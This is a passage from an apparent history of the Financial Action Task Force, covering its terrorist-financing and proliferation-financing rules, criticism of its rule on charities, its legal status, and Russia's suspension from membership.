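This is a good reason for wanting the rules to apply everywhere, but it does not explain why those who had to follow them should have no vote, or why a member with a serious fault got years of letters and visits while an outsider could go straight onto a public list. The FATF has since dealt with part of the complaint. Three countries from the first blacklist later became members: Russia in 2003, Israel in 2018 and Indonesia in 2023. Members can now be listed too. AML Intelligence (2024) reported that Turkey, on the grey list since 2021 over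 money laundering and terrorist financing, came off in June 2024 after an FATF team met the Turkish authorities. Vice-president Cevdet Yilmaz said the removal had made international investors more confident in Turkey's financial system. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his government still thought the FATF's opinion worth announcing to investors 28 years after the first public statement about Turkey.

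## Taking on new tasks: terrorist financing from 2001 and proliferation financing from 2008

Until October 2001 the FATF wrote rules only about money that came from crime. Terrorists also use lawful money, such as wages and donations. In the year before the attacks of 11 September, the FATF's experts could not agree on whether laundering laws should cover such money. According to the FATF's *Report on Money Laundering Typologies* (2001), some wanted special measures against terrorist money. Others thought it enough that terrorism already counted as a serious crime, and said that "further refinement of specific anti-terrorism measures should take place elsewhere". In early September 2001 the FATF chose the topics for its next study of laundering methods, and terrorism was not among them.

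### Seven weeks in 2001

The United Nations acted first, on the night of 28 September, when the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 in a three-minute meeting (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution*, 2001). The resolution required every country to make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, freeze the assets of people involved in such acts "without delay", and forbid anyone on its territory to supply those people with money or financial services. Governments had 90 days to report to a new Council committee on what they had done.

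The Council took much of the resolution's wording from a 1999 UN convention on terrorist financing, which did not yet have the 22 ratifications it needed. The resolution bound all UN members immediately, but it did not define terrorism and included no instructions for banks.

The G7 gave that work to the FATF. On 6 October, the G7 finance ministers welcomed the FATF's decision to hold an extraordinary plenary in Washington at the end of the month "to expand its mandate" (G7, 2001). The FATF had called the meeting at the G7's request, according to International Information Programs (2001), a US State Department news service. The ministers' action plan listed what the plenary should produce, beginning with special recommendations on terrorist financing and a revision of the Forty Recommendations.

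The outcome was therefore largely settled by the time delegates from 31 members and 18 regional bodies and observer organisations met on 29 October. Paul O'Neill, the US Treasury secretary, opened the plenary by asking for new recommendations, and two days later the FATF's president, Clarie Lo of Hong Kong, announced eight. They came only seven weeks after the attacks, though the FATF's anniversary history dates them to "a few months after".

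The officials in the plenary expanded the FATF's task themselves, halfway through a five-year mandate. The ministers of all the members renewed the mandate, with the new work included, only in 2004.

### The Special Recommendations

The eight recommendations of 2001 and the ninth of 2004 were short, and most of them closely resembled one of the Forty Recommendations. *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (International Information Programs, 2001) contains the text of the first eight.

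| | What each country should do | Earlier FATF rule | Number since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ratify the 1999 convention and carry out the UN resolutions | Ratify the Vienna Convention | 36 |
| II | Make it a crime to finance terrorism, terrorist acts and terrorist organisations, and treat this as a predicate offence | Make laundering a crime | 5 |
| III | Freeze terrorists' assets without delay, and be able to confiscate them | Freeze and confiscate laundered property | 6 |
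| IV | Require banks and other covered businesses to report suspicions linked to terrorism | Report suspicions of crime | 20 |
| V | Help other countries' investigations and deny suspects a safe haven | Legal assistance and extradition | 37 to 40 |
| VI | License or register everyone who transmits money, including informal networks | Apply the rules to non-bank firms | 14 |
| VII | Make sure the sender's name, address and account number travel with a transfer | None | 16 |
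| VIII | Review the laws on organisations that terrorists could abuse, and prevent the misuse of non-profit organisations | None | 8 |
| IX (2004) | Detect cash that people carry across borders, and stop it if it is suspicious or falsely declared | Consider monitoring cash at borders | 32 |

The drafting was quick because it borrowed from existing rules, as it had in 1990. Recommendations I, II, IV and V apply existing duties to another crime. Recommendation VI covers informal transfer systems such as hawala, closing a gap that mattered more for terrorism than for drugs. In hawala, a broker in one city takes a customer's cash and a partner in another city pays the same amount to the recipient. The two brokers settle their debts later, so no transfer between the customer and the recipient passes through a bank.

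The rule on wire transfers had no predecessor in the Forty Recommendations, but before the September 2001 attacks the FATF's experts had complained that the international messaging system for banks had a field for the sender's details that no one was required to fill in. Special Recommendation VIII, on charities and other non-profit organisations, was the only one based on neither an earlier rule nor a finished study.

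The timetable was much tighter than anything in the 1990s. Members had to assess themselves by 31 December 2001 and comply with all eight recommendations by June 2002. That month, the FATF would also start identifying countries without adequate measures and discussing possible countermeasures against them. A Treasury official, Jimmy Gurulé, told reporters that the threat of public exposure had already made countries act against money laundering and should work against terrorist financing too, according to International Information Programs (2001).

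Countries outside the FATF could take part on the same terms as members. According to a progress statement held by the G7 Research Group, over 100 jurisdictions had sent in self-assessments by September 2002, and most regional bodies had added terrorist financing to their mandates. A completed questionnaire is weak evidence that a country has changed its laws, as members' answers in 1991 had shown. Parliaments also acted more slowly than finance ministries. On 1 February 2002 only 16 countries had ratified the 1999 convention, so at least twelve of the FATF's member countries had not.

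With the ninth recommendation, the members settled the question of whether to monitor cash at borders, which they had put off since 1990. The evidence for doing so was mixed. In a three-month operation around the Baltic, customs officers and police from ten jurisdictions recorded about 2,500 movements of cash worth $78.2 million, which led to five criminal investigations and one conviction. The operation revealed a large amount of unmonitored money, but little of it turned out to be criminal. In July 2004 the FATF's president, Claes Norgren of Sweden, spoke of making it harder for terrorists and criminals "to smuggle their cash", according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Plenary Report* (2004). The new rule followed in October, after fourteen years in which concern about drug money had not produced one. It calls on countries to have travellers declare large sums or disclose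 them when asked.

### Why laundering rules fit terrorism poorly

A bank has a reasonable chance of noticing the Miami dealer from the earlier example, because a small restaurant deposits more cash than it could earn. Suppose instead that a shop assistant gives $50 a month from her wages to a charity that does real relief work. The charity wires $8,000 to a field office, where an employee hands part of it to an armed group. The wages are lawful, the sums are ordinary, and the attack takes place after the money has left the banks. Money-laundering investigators start with a crime and look for its proceeds, but this money did not come from a crime.

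Terrorist financing also posed a legal problem. If laundering means hiding the proceeds of crime, donating lawfully earned money to terrorists is not laundering, and some countries could not help foreign investigators trace such donations. In Special Recommendation II, the FATF called on countries to make terrorist financing itself a crime.

The legal change did not make terrorist money easier to detect. The FATF puts the cost of the 11 September attacks at about $500,000. According to FATF (2002), most of the hijackers' individual transfers were below $10,000, and most were plain wire transfers. The hijackers appeared to be foreign students living on grants or money from their parents, and the FATF concluded that their banks would have had no reason to look more closely. The reporting duty in Special Recommendation IV would therefore probably not have exposed them.

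Banks can more easily check customers' names against a list. In one case from the same report, a bank noticed that a customer's name resembled one on a UN sanctions list. Since April 2001 he had emptied his savings account, sold his securities early and cashed in a life insurance policy, and in late August he sent the last of the money abroad. The money was gone by the time his file reached prosecutors in October, and the similar name did not prove that he was the listed man.

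Some terrorist groups are easier to detect because they live by kidnapping, extortion, drug trafficking or fraud and have to launder what they earn. In one case, banks reported $9 million that 37 people and four businesses had moved through 44 accounts, partly by splitting up cash deposits, a technique familiar from drug investigations. Rick McDonell, then the FATF's executive secretary, told a UN committee in *Tackling terrorism financing* (McDonell, 2012) that the FATF took on its new role because criminals and terrorist financiers generally move money by the same methods. He was right about the methods, but knowing them does little to help a bank identify a terrorist whose account looks like that of a student living on an allowance.

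### Later resolutions on terrorist money

In July 2005 the Security Council used Resolution 1617 to "strongly urge" all countries to implement the Forty Recommendations and the Nine Special Recommendations on terrorist financing. The resolution added no new duties on terrorist financing to those of 2001.

By then the FATF's rule was wider than the Security Council's in one respect. Resolution 1373 required countries to punish people who funded terrorist acts. The FATF also wanted them to punish people who funded a terrorist organisation, even if nobody could link the money to a particular attack. This matters because a prosecutor may be able to prove that someone paid an armed group's rent but not what the group was planning.

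The Council adopted the wider version in Resolution 2462 of March 2019. According to the United Nations' *Security Council adopts landmark resolution on countering terrorism financing*, countries should have serious criminal offences for funding terrorist organisations or individual terrorists "for any purpose", as the FATF already required. France led the work on the resolution. In *UN Security Council*, Billingslea (2019), then the FATF's president, thanked France and linked the resolution to a conference on terrorist financing that President Macron had held in Paris the year before.

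Terrorist attacks continued to speed up the FATF's work. In 2015, a year of attacks in Paris and many other cities, it extended its rules to cover people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups. It says at least 47 countries passed new laws as a result. It also examined whether nearly 200 jurisdictions had made terrorist financing a crime and could freeze terrorists' assets, and 96 countries then passed laws to fix the faults it found. Both figures for new laws come from the FATF itself, and they don't cover prosecutions or prevented attacks.

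### North Korea, Iran and the rule on weapons programmes

The Security Council also created the first duties on proliferation financing. In Resolution 1540 of April 2004, it required countries to prohibit the financing of weapons of mass destruction for terrorists and other non-state groups. It adopted Resolution 1718 on North Korea on 14 October 2006, five days after that country's first nuclear test, and Resolution 1737 on Iran in December. Both resolutions required every country to freeze the assets of people and companies that the Council listed for their part in the weapons programmes.

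Proliferation financing is even harder for a bank to detect than terrorist financing. A weapons programme buys pumps, valves and machine tools that factories also use, and it does so through trading companies with ordinary names. The payment matches the invoice and the goods exist. The problem is the final user, whose identity the bank may have no way of knowing.

The FATF published guidance on the two countries' sanctions in June 2007. It revised its mandate on 12 April 2008, according to *Financial Action Task Force Issues Revised Mandate for 2008-2012* (Zagaris, 2008), and named proliferation financing as an example of the new threats it would respond to. A study followed on 18 June, which was meant to help the FATF decide whether it needed new measures (Iran Watch, 2008). In October 2008 the FATF set up a project team to work out policy options, and in February 2010 it published the team's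 findings as *Combating Proliferation Financing* (FATF, 2010). The members adopted a rule on proliferation financing in February 2012.

That rule, Recommendation 7, is narrow. Under it, countries should freeze the assets of anyone on the Council's proliferation lists without delay, ideally within hours of a new listing, and make sure that nobody supplies them with money. The FATF did not ask countries to create a general crime of proliferation financing or to make banks report suspicions of it, although it had asked for both measures against terrorist financing. The rule does not cover a company that buys parts for a missile programme if the company is not on a list and does not act for anyone who is.

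In October 2020 the members added a duty to look for such connections. Governments, banks and the other covered businesses now have to assess the risk that someone will break or evade the UN's freezing orders through them, and act to reduce it. A bank that finances machinery exports to a port near North Korea, for instance, should ask who owns the importing company. The 2010 report had already included an annex on applying a risk-based approach to proliferation financing, and clearer rules on proliferation had been a theme of the American presidency of the FATF under Marshall Billingslea in 2018–19. In April 2024 the FATF's ministers were still encouraging all jurisdictions to put the measures into practice, according to the trade newsletter WTTL.

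### Did the expansion happen in 2008 or 2012?

The FATF expanded its mandate to proliferation in 2008. The revised mandate of that April included the subject, and WMD Junction's *International Task Force Takes Aim at Illicit Proliferation Funding* also dates the expansion to 2008. The FATF's anniversary history incorrectly gives the year as 2012.

In April 2012, the FATF's ministers described proliferation financing in their *Declaration of the Ministers and Representatives of the Financial Action Task Force* as an area "envisaged in the revised FATF mandate adopted in 2008", for which the FATF had since developed a new standard. The members accepted the task in 2008 and wrote the rule in 2012, and the history counts from the later date. With terrorist financing, they had done both on the same day in 2001. The year 2008 is the better starting point for judging how fast the FATF works, because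 counting from 2012 leaves out nearly four years of preparation.

### Forty-nine recommendations become forty

By 2012 governments had to read two lists of recommendations side by side. The duty to report suspicions appeared in both Recommendation 13 of the main text and Special Recommendation IV, and both lists had rules on treaties and legal assistance. The members merged the lists in February 2012. They combined overlapping rules and gave subjects such as wire transfers, charities and cash couriers numbers in the main text. They also combined enough of the older rules to keep the total at forty, even after adding a new one on proliferation financing.

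The revision also put the risk-based approach at the core of the standard. Under the new Recommendation 1, each country must first assess its own risks. Banks may apply simpler checks to low-risk customers and must apply stricter ones to high-risk customers. The members also added serious tax crimes to the predicate offences and extended the extra checks on senior foreign officials to senior domestic officials where the risk is higher.

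The 2012 merger made the standard easier to use, but it also made the Special Recommendations of 2001, such as those on charities and freezing orders, look as ordinary as the rules on customer identification. Members had written the Special Recommendations within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and a separate list would have been easier to review as a whole.

### Virtual assets and fraud

The FATF first reported on virtual currencies in June 2014. Its guidance the following year focused on exchanges where customers swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because these connect cryptocurrency to regulated finance. In March 2018 the G20 finance ministers asked the FATF to do more, and in October it amended its standard to cover "virtual assets", which includes any digital form of value that people can trade, transfer or use for payment. In June 2019 the FATF added a detailed note, under which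 countries should license or register firms that exchange, transfer or hold these assets, and the firms should identify their customers and report suspicions. The firms must also pass on the sender's and recipient's details with a transfer, as banks do under the rule that began as Special Recommendation VII.

Fraud had been on the FATF's minimum list of predicate offences since 2003, so it needed no new mandate. In April 2026 the FATF's ministers gave it higher priority, which the plenary confirmed with its October report. In April the ministers also welcomed the revised payment transparency rules that members had adopted in June 2025. Those rules too descend from Special Recommendation VII, but they are meant partly to protect people who are tricked into sending money to the wrong account, which was not an aim in October 2001.

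### What determined the speed?

| | Trigger | Time to a new rule | Earlier UN obligation | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist financing | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Under 2 months | Resolution 1373 | The G7, above all the United States |
| Proliferation financing | North Korean test and Iranian nuclear programme, 2006 | 64 months from Resolution 1718; 46 from the 2008 mandate | Resolutions 1540, 1718 and 1737 | Probably the United States and its allies |
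| Virtual assets | Growth of cryptocurrency trading | 7 months from the G20's request; 15 to the detailed note | None specific | The G20 and the American presidency |
| Fraud | Growth of online scams and scam centres | No new mandate or offence; a report 6 months after the ministers' decision | None specific | The FATF's own ministers |

UN obligations do not explain why some rules took longer than others. The UN had already required governments to freeze assets linked to terrorist financing and proliferation financing, yet the rule on the first took seven weeks and the rule on the second took more than five years. The rules on virtual assets took seven months, although no UN resolution required them.

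Political attention explains more. After the attacks in New York and Washington, no finance minister wanted to hold up an agreement, whereas weapons sanctions divided governments and mattered to fewer of them. The FATF also studied proliferation financing before it wrote a rule, whereas in 2001 it wrote the terrorist financing rules first. It had already done the groundwork on virtual assets when the G20 asked, so the seven months it took followed more than four years of work. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, and the list leaves out subjects that governments may have suggested and the FATF declined.

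### Fast response or mission creep?

The case for giving new tasks to an existing body is strongest for 2001. By then the FATF had the members, chair, staff and way of checking compliance that a new organisation would have needed. It also had six regional bodies and a blacklist that governments already feared. A new organisation would have needed time to start work, as the FATF itself had taken nine months from the Paris summit to produce its first text. The obvious alternative was the 1999 convention, but it had still not entered into force when the FATF's members finished assessing themselves. The FATF could also tell finance ministries how to achieve what Resolution 1373 required of governments.

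Critics object that the FATF applied tools made for one problem to others because it had them at hand. In 2012 the researcher Ben Hayes went further and called its work on terrorism "policy laundering", meaning that governments agreed on intrusive rules in a closed international meeting and then presented them at home as obligations they could not refuse. The events of October 2001 give him some support. The G7 said what it wanted, the plenary adopted it just over three weeks later, and parliaments then had eight months to comply. But most of the new duties came from Resolution 1373, which was binding regardless of the FATF.

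The rule on charities is the critics' best evidence. Resolution 1373 does not mention charities, but in Special Recommendation VIII the FATF's members declared non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. Three months later, in its study of methods, the FATF reported several cases of charities raising or moving terrorist money. It also wrote that the presence of a charity was unlikely to be a useful warning sign by itself, and that the issue needed more study. By then governments were already rewriting their laws based on the earlier, stronger statement.

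Banks and governments acted on it in ways that hurt charities. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American group, about two thirds of US non-profits that worked abroad reported problems with their banks, most often delayed transfers. A late transfer can delay a relief agency's deliveries of fuel or medicine. The FATF was only one cause. Banks also feared American sanctions and fines, and they earned little from small charities that sent money to risky places.

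Some governments used the rules against their critics. In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money laundering office asked banks for the records of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including journalists and human rights groups. In December 2020, a month before a general election, Uganda froze the accounts of two civil society groups that it accused of financing terrorism, then unfroze them after the vote. The FATF gave both governments an international standard to cite, and its evaluations had for years pressed countries to do more about charities. It did not create the intention to harass opponents, since both governments had other means of doing so.

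The Security Council's texts had a similar weakness at first. Resolution 1373 mentions human rights only in connection with refugees, and the eight Special Recommendations do not mention them. In Resolution 2462, the Council demanded that measures against terrorism comply with humanitarian, human rights and refugee law, as the United Nations reported. The Charity & Security Network still thought the resolution defined the prohibited conduct broadly, since it covers money and services that benefit a terrorist group even indirectly. An aid convoy that pays a toll to the armed group controlling a road might be at risk. In December 2022, the Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions regimes.

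The FATF corrected its rule on non-profit organisations in stages. In June 2016, after a campaign by a coalition of charities, it deleted the words "particularly vulnerable" and told countries to identify the minority of organisations that were at risk. In 2021 it published a review of the unintended effects of its standards, including the undue targeting of these organisations. In 2023 it amended the rule again to require that any measures be focused, proportionate and based on risk, so a government that treats every charity as a suspect now goes against the FATF's text.

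The charge of mission creep is therefore fair for the charity rule and weaker for the rest. The rules on freezing assets explained how to carry out duties that the Security Council had already imposed, and the rule on wire transfers filled a gap that experts had described before the attacks. For the charity rule, the members had only a few cases to draw on, with no UN text or study. They wrote it in seven weeks to meet a deadline and took almost fifteen years to withdraw its central claim. A body that decides by consensus is prone to such delays, because a mistaken rule stays in force until every member agrees to change it.

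## Holding authority without a treaty

The FATF's members decide by consensus, and the OECD supplies its staff. A government that disagreed with the charity rule could have ignored it without breaking international law. Ministers stated in paragraph 48 of the FATF's *Mandate* (2019) that the document "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Members "commit" to carrying out the Recommendations, but only politically. British law, however, imposes a duty that closely follows one of the Recommendations, under which a bank cashier who ignores an obviously suspicious deposit can go to prison for up to five years.

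### Is the FATF an international organisation?

The FATF's legal status matters most when something goes wrong. For example, the FATF might put a country on the grey list by mistake, and foreign banks might then stop dealing with that country. If the FATF is legally an international organisation, the country could in principle hold it responsible. If the FATF is only a series of meetings, the country would have to pursue the forty members individually, and each could answer that it had only joined in a recommendation.

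Sara De Vido, who analysed the 2012 text in *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, found arguments for and against treating the FATF as an international organisation. It has no binding founding document, and ministers can change its structure whenever they like. Its mandate never uses the word "parties", the usual term for states bound by a treaty. On the other hand, the FATF issues documents in its own name and meets all year round like a permanent body, and its evaluations have changed national laws. Ministers also endorsed a mandate that the FATF had prepared, and they have never rejected one of its documents. De Vido concluded that the FATF and bodies like it are becoming organisations in fact. She left open whether their legal status depends on what governments intended or on rules of international law. No international court had decided the question when she wrote in 2015.

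Officials in the FATF plenary take instructions from their ministries, so they seldom adopt anything their ministers would reject.

The usual legal definition of an international organisation also counts against the FATF. In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission defined one as a body established by a treaty or "other instrument governed by international law", with its own legal personality. The FATF's mandate expressly has no legal effect, so it hardly qualifies as such an instrument. A 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice gives some support to the opposite view, because the court inferred the UN's legal personality largely from the functions its members had given it, but those members had signed a treaty. The FATF is therefore probably not an international organisation in law, though it works like one.

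The 2019 mandate did little to settle the matter. Ministers made the FATF permanent by removing its end date. They also strengthened the members' promise from "implement" to "fully implement" the Recommendations, but kept the legal disclaimer.

Even a non-binding FATF text can require formal approval from governments. Before the FATF's ministers met in April 2026, the European Commission needed permission from the EU's national governments to sign the ministers' declaration on the EU's behalf. The governments voted in writing between 7 and 9 April, and all agreed. The Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026) calls the declaration a "non-binding instrument". The vote was needed because of a 2016 ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding text with Switzerland without the Council's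 prior approval.

Even a declaration without legal force can require a formal decision at home. Adopting one was still much quicker than concluding a treaty, which would have needed negotiations, ratification and, in many cases, a vote of the European Parliament.

### How national and European law took over the standard

Only national or European law can put a duty on a bank. In most countries, parliament passes an act on money laundering and a ministry or supervisor adds detailed rules. Examiners compare these texts with the FATF's standards, so legislators have a reason to stay close to the standards' wording.

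The United States also gave legal effect to the FATF's judgments about other countries, including future ones. Under section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, American banks must run stricter checks on certain accounts they hold for a foreign bank if its licence comes from a country that an intergovernmental body has designated as uncooperative in fighting money laundering. The designation counts only if the United States belongs to that body and its representative agreed, so other governments cannot impose the checks on American banks by themselves.

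In Europe, the 1991 directive put much of the standard into binding law within about a year of the standard's publication. By the FATF's count, the directive covered fifteen of the forty recommendations. A directive obliges each member state to achieve a result by a set date. The Commission can take a government that fails to do so to court, as it did with Austria over the savings books, whereas the FATF could threaten to suspend Austria but could not sue it.

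The EU sometimes followed the FATF and sometimes acted first. Its directives of 2005 and 2015 followed the FATF's revisions of 2003 and 2012, but it extended its rules to lawyers, accountants and estate agents in 2001, two years before the FATF did. Governments that belonged to both bodies could adopt a rule in one and then argue for it in the other.

In 2024 the EU adopted a new package of laws, including a regulation that applies from July 2027. Unlike a directive, a regulation binds banks without each country having to pass its own law. The package also created an authority in Frankfurt to supervise some of the riskiest financial firms directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025) notes that the current anti-laundering directive gives no legal basis for acting on proliferation financing, and that the new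 regulation will. The regulation will start to apply more than fifteen years after the FATF adopted Recommendation 7 on the subject, although the EU has frozen the assets of people on the UN's lists under separate sanctions laws.

The EU has its own list of high-risk countries, which usually follows the FATF's. In June 2025 the European Commission added ten countries that had agreed action plans with the FATF, among them Monaco, Kenya and Venezuela, and removed eight others. The FATF's grey list does not itself call for extra checks, but EU law requires banks in every member state to apply enhanced checks to business with countries on the EU list.

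### One recommendation at a bank counter

The FATF's rule on reporting suspicions, now Recommendation 20, shows how a FATF standard takes effect without a treaty. A bank cashier in Leeds might notice a small restaurant depositing far more cash than a business its size could earn.

| Text | Who has to act | What they risk by doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| FATF Recommendation 16 of 1990, now 20 | Governments | A poor evaluation, and perhaps a listing |
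| Article 6 of the European directive of 1991 | EU member states | A case before the Court of Justice |
| Section 330 of the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 | People who work in banks and other covered businesses | Up to five years in prison |
| The bank's own procedures | The cashier | Disciplinary action |

The directive made such reports compulsory before the FATF did, and in 1993 Parliament made it a crime in Britain to fail to report suspected drug laundering. The 2002 act extended the duty on banks to the proceeds of any crime. It also covered employees who had reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if they suspected nothing. The FATF added the same test to its own text a year later.

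The cashier in Leeds can do her duty without knowing any of this. She only has to tell the bank's nominated officer, a colleague who handles such reports. The officer decides whether to inform the National Crime Agency, and commits an offence by failing to pass on a well-founded suspicion. Neither may warn the restaurant in a way that could harm an investigation. An employee who noticed nothing suspicious has a defence if the bank never trained her, which gives the bank a reason to hold the annual training.

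Britain kept the duty to report suspected money laundering after it left the EU in 2020. No treaty on money laundering obliges Parliament to keep section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act in its present form, but repealing it would bring a bad evaluation from the Financial Action Task Force.

Banks face greater legal risk than their cashiers do. In 2021 NatWest pleaded guilty to failing to monitor a Bradford gold dealer that had deposited about £264 million in cash, and a court fined the bank almost £265 million. Staff who handled the cash had reported their suspicions internally, as the law required, but the bank did not act on them properly.

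### The Security Council, the IMF and the World Bank

The UN Security Council has urged all countries to apply the FATF's standard in several resolutions, including those of 2005 and 2019. The UN Charter requires member states to carry out the Council's decisions, but they have no legal duty to do what it only urges. A country would therefore break international law by failing to freeze terrorist assets, but not by ignoring the FATF's rule on customer records. The Council's support still mattered because governments outside the FATF had complained that a rich countries' club had no right to tell them what to do, and the Council could respond on behalf of the UN, to which they all belonged.

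The UN conventions on organised crime (2000) and corruption (2003) also refer to the standard indirectly, by calling on their parties to use the work of multilateral bodies against money laundering as a guideline. The negotiators of the 2000 convention recorded that they had the Forty Recommendations particularly in mind.

The FATF in turn revises its standards to match those of the UN Security Council. In June 2026 it amended Recommendation 6, on terrorists' assets, to include the exemption for humanitarian aid that the Council had adopted in December 2022. For the three and a half years in between, governments that applied the Council's exemption were working with an FATF rule that did not mention it.

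The IMF and the World Bank extended the FATF's reach, because nearly every country belongs to both and many borrow from them. In 2002 they began a trial in which their staff assessed countries against the FATF's standard. Many of their member governments thought the blacklist of 2000 was coercive, and the FATF agreed not to start another round of listing during the trial. The two institutions made the assessments permanent in 2004. They now cover money laundering in their reviews of countries' financial systems, and they pay for training and legal advice.

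A loan condition can make the standard nearly obligatory. When the IMF lent to Pakistan in 2019, the programme included a benchmark on the action plan Pakistan had agreed with the FATF for getting off the grey list. Pakistan could still have refused, but it needed the money.

The FATF also asks organisations that observe its meetings to endorse the Recommendations. Its mandate lists Interpol, the World Bank and the UN's drugs and crime office among these observers, and all three have a much firmer legal basis than the FATF.

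### Why banks go further than the law

A bank in a small country usually pays and receives dollars, pounds or euros through an account at a large bank in New York, London or Frankfurt. The large bank must know who its customer is and what kinds of payments pass through the account. If the FATF lists the small country, these checks cost more and mistakes become riskier. If the account earns little, the large bank saves money by closing it.

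In its *Statement on Russia FATF* (2022), the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions predicted that if Russia were blacklisted, many Western banks would find it easier to stop working with Russian clients than to apply stricter controls. The group was campaigning for the listing and had reason to stress its power, but the reasoning applies to any listed country whose business is worth less to a bank than the cost of checking it.

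Studies of payments and investment reach similar conclusions. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used data from the bank messaging system SWIFT and found in 2016 that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. In 2021 the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of national output on average. This very large estimate calls for some caution, because countries often already have weak institutions or political trouble when they are listed, which would put off investors anyway. Kida and Paetzold tried to allow for this statistically, but no method can remove the problem completely.

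If these findings are roughly right, the most powerful penalty for ignoring the FATF comes from private firms that withdraw without any government telling them to. The FATF cannot easily control this penalty, as charities found when banks delayed their transfers.

### Four explanations of why it lasted

Political scientists have mostly asked why countries adopted the FATF's rules, not why the FATF survived. The two questions are related, because ministers would have had little reason to keep renewing the FATF if no country had applied its rules.

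In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner attributes this authority to the market power of the United States and the EU. He argues that foreign firms need access to both markets, so when Washington and Brussels agree on a rule, most other countries follow it. If many of those countries object, the two powers avoid universal organisations and act through a small club. Drezner compared finance with subjects such as the internet and genetically modified food, and found that results depended on whether the great powers agreed. The FATF's blacklist of 2000 was one of his cases. This kind of comparison is better at showing who got their way than why a particular parliament passed a particular law.

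Julia Morse focused instead on banks and investors, arguing that they treat a FATF listing as information about risk and that their reaction pushes governments to act. In a 2019 article and in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), she compared the FATF's lists from 2010 onwards with when countries changed their laws on terrorist financing. Listed countries were more likely to bring their laws into line with FATF standards. Her evidence on timing is the best of the four, but it concerns the text of laws more than how police and banks applied them.

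In *The Money Laundry* (2011), J. C. Sharman asked why poor countries had adopted an expensive system when there was little evidence that it reduced crime and many of them had hardly any financial sector to protect. From interviews and case studies, he concluded that they did so partly under threat of blacklisting, but also because they copied what respectable states do and wanted to look no worse than competitors.

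Sharman then tested whether firms obeyed the rules. With Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson, he sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies for clients, posing as consultants who wanted to stay anonymous. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had more of a reputation to repair, followed the rule better than firms in the rich countries that had written it. The experiment fits Sharman's account well, but it also fits Drezner's, since powerful countries can neglect their own rules with little consequence.

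Mark Nance thought the other accounts overstated the role of coercion. In a 2018 article he described the FATF's work as a cycle of learning, in which members set broad goals, let each country decide how to meet them, compare the results through peer review and then revise the goals. He based this on the FATF's own procedures and history. His account fits the 1990s especially well, when examiners found loopholes that the members closed in 2003.

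Tom Keatinge of RUSI takes the opposite view of peer review, arguing in *It's Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force* that thirty years of evaluations have overburdened countries and the FATF itself. If he is right, much of what Nance calls learning has become routine. Keatinge would give the assessments to a professional, non-partisan body and leave the FATF to work on new threats.

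The FATF's record supports each explanation somewhere and embarrasses it somewhere else:

| Explanation | Fits well | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power pressure | The G7 got rules on terrorist money within weeks in 2001 | Western members could not get Russia onto the blacklist |
| Market enforcement | Governments pass laws quickly when listed | Compliance among members rose from 1993, before any list |
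| Imitation and reputation | Countries with few banks adopted the full system | Turkey and Austria put up with years of criticism from their peers |
| Learning through peer review | The 2003 revision dealt with faults that examiners had found | The claim about charities stood for almost fifteen years |

A better test would separate the effect of the FATF's opinion from the effect of the law that enforces it, which is possible because the FATF and the EU have changed their lists at different times. The FATF removed the United Arab Emirates, Gibraltar, Barbados and Uganda from its grey list in February 2024, but the European Commission did not remove them from its own list until the middle of 2025. The FATF also added Monaco about a year before the EU did. If payments from European banks recovered as soon as the FATF delisted a country, markets follow the FATF itself, as Morse's account suggests.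 If they recovered only when the EU acted, the banks were following their own regulators, which would favour Drezner's argument. Researchers could make the comparison with the kind of payment data that Collin and his colleagues used.

For now, it seems most likely that different explanations hold for different periods. Peer review and the European directive explain much of what members did in the 1990s. After 2000, pressure from banks did more to influence countries outside the group, and that pressure depended on American and European regulators who could fine the banks. Drezner's and Morse's accounts therefore disagree less than they appear to.

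None of these pressures works well on the United States. A bank that avoided the dollar to punish the country would mostly hurt itself. In 2016 examiners gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who owns companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, which took effect in 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

### Russia: what members could do and what consensus prevented

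The war in Ukraine tested the FATF's power over a large member. In June 2022 the other members barred Russia from leadership posts and from decisions on standards, governance and membership, according to Vixio's *FATF Suspends Russia Membership, Adds Nigeria, South Africa To Greylist*. In October they excluded it from project teams. On 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion, they suspended its membership. The FATF had threatened to suspend Austria in 2000 but had never before suspended a member.

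The mandate has no clause on suspension. It provides only that the plenary decides on membership and on "any other matter governing the business and affairs of the FATF", which left the members free to invent a procedure for suspending Russia. They did not use the 1995 policy, under which a country could lose its membership for failing to apply the Recommendations. Instead, they said that Russia's actions ran counter to the FATF's "core principles" and to its members' commitment to cooperation and mutual respect. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, used similar words when she praised the "historic decision" (Orrick, 2023). A treaty would probably have required firmer grounds for suspension, or at least given Russia's lawyers a text to cite in challenging it.

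The FATF works by consensus, yet it suspended Russia in February 2023, surely over Russia's objection. It could probably do so because the restrictions of June 2022 had already removed Russia's say in decisions on membership. The FATF has not explained how it overcame or disregarded Russia's objections in June. Consensus usually means that nobody objects strongly enough to make the chair stop, and a chair can treat the country under discussion as an interested party.

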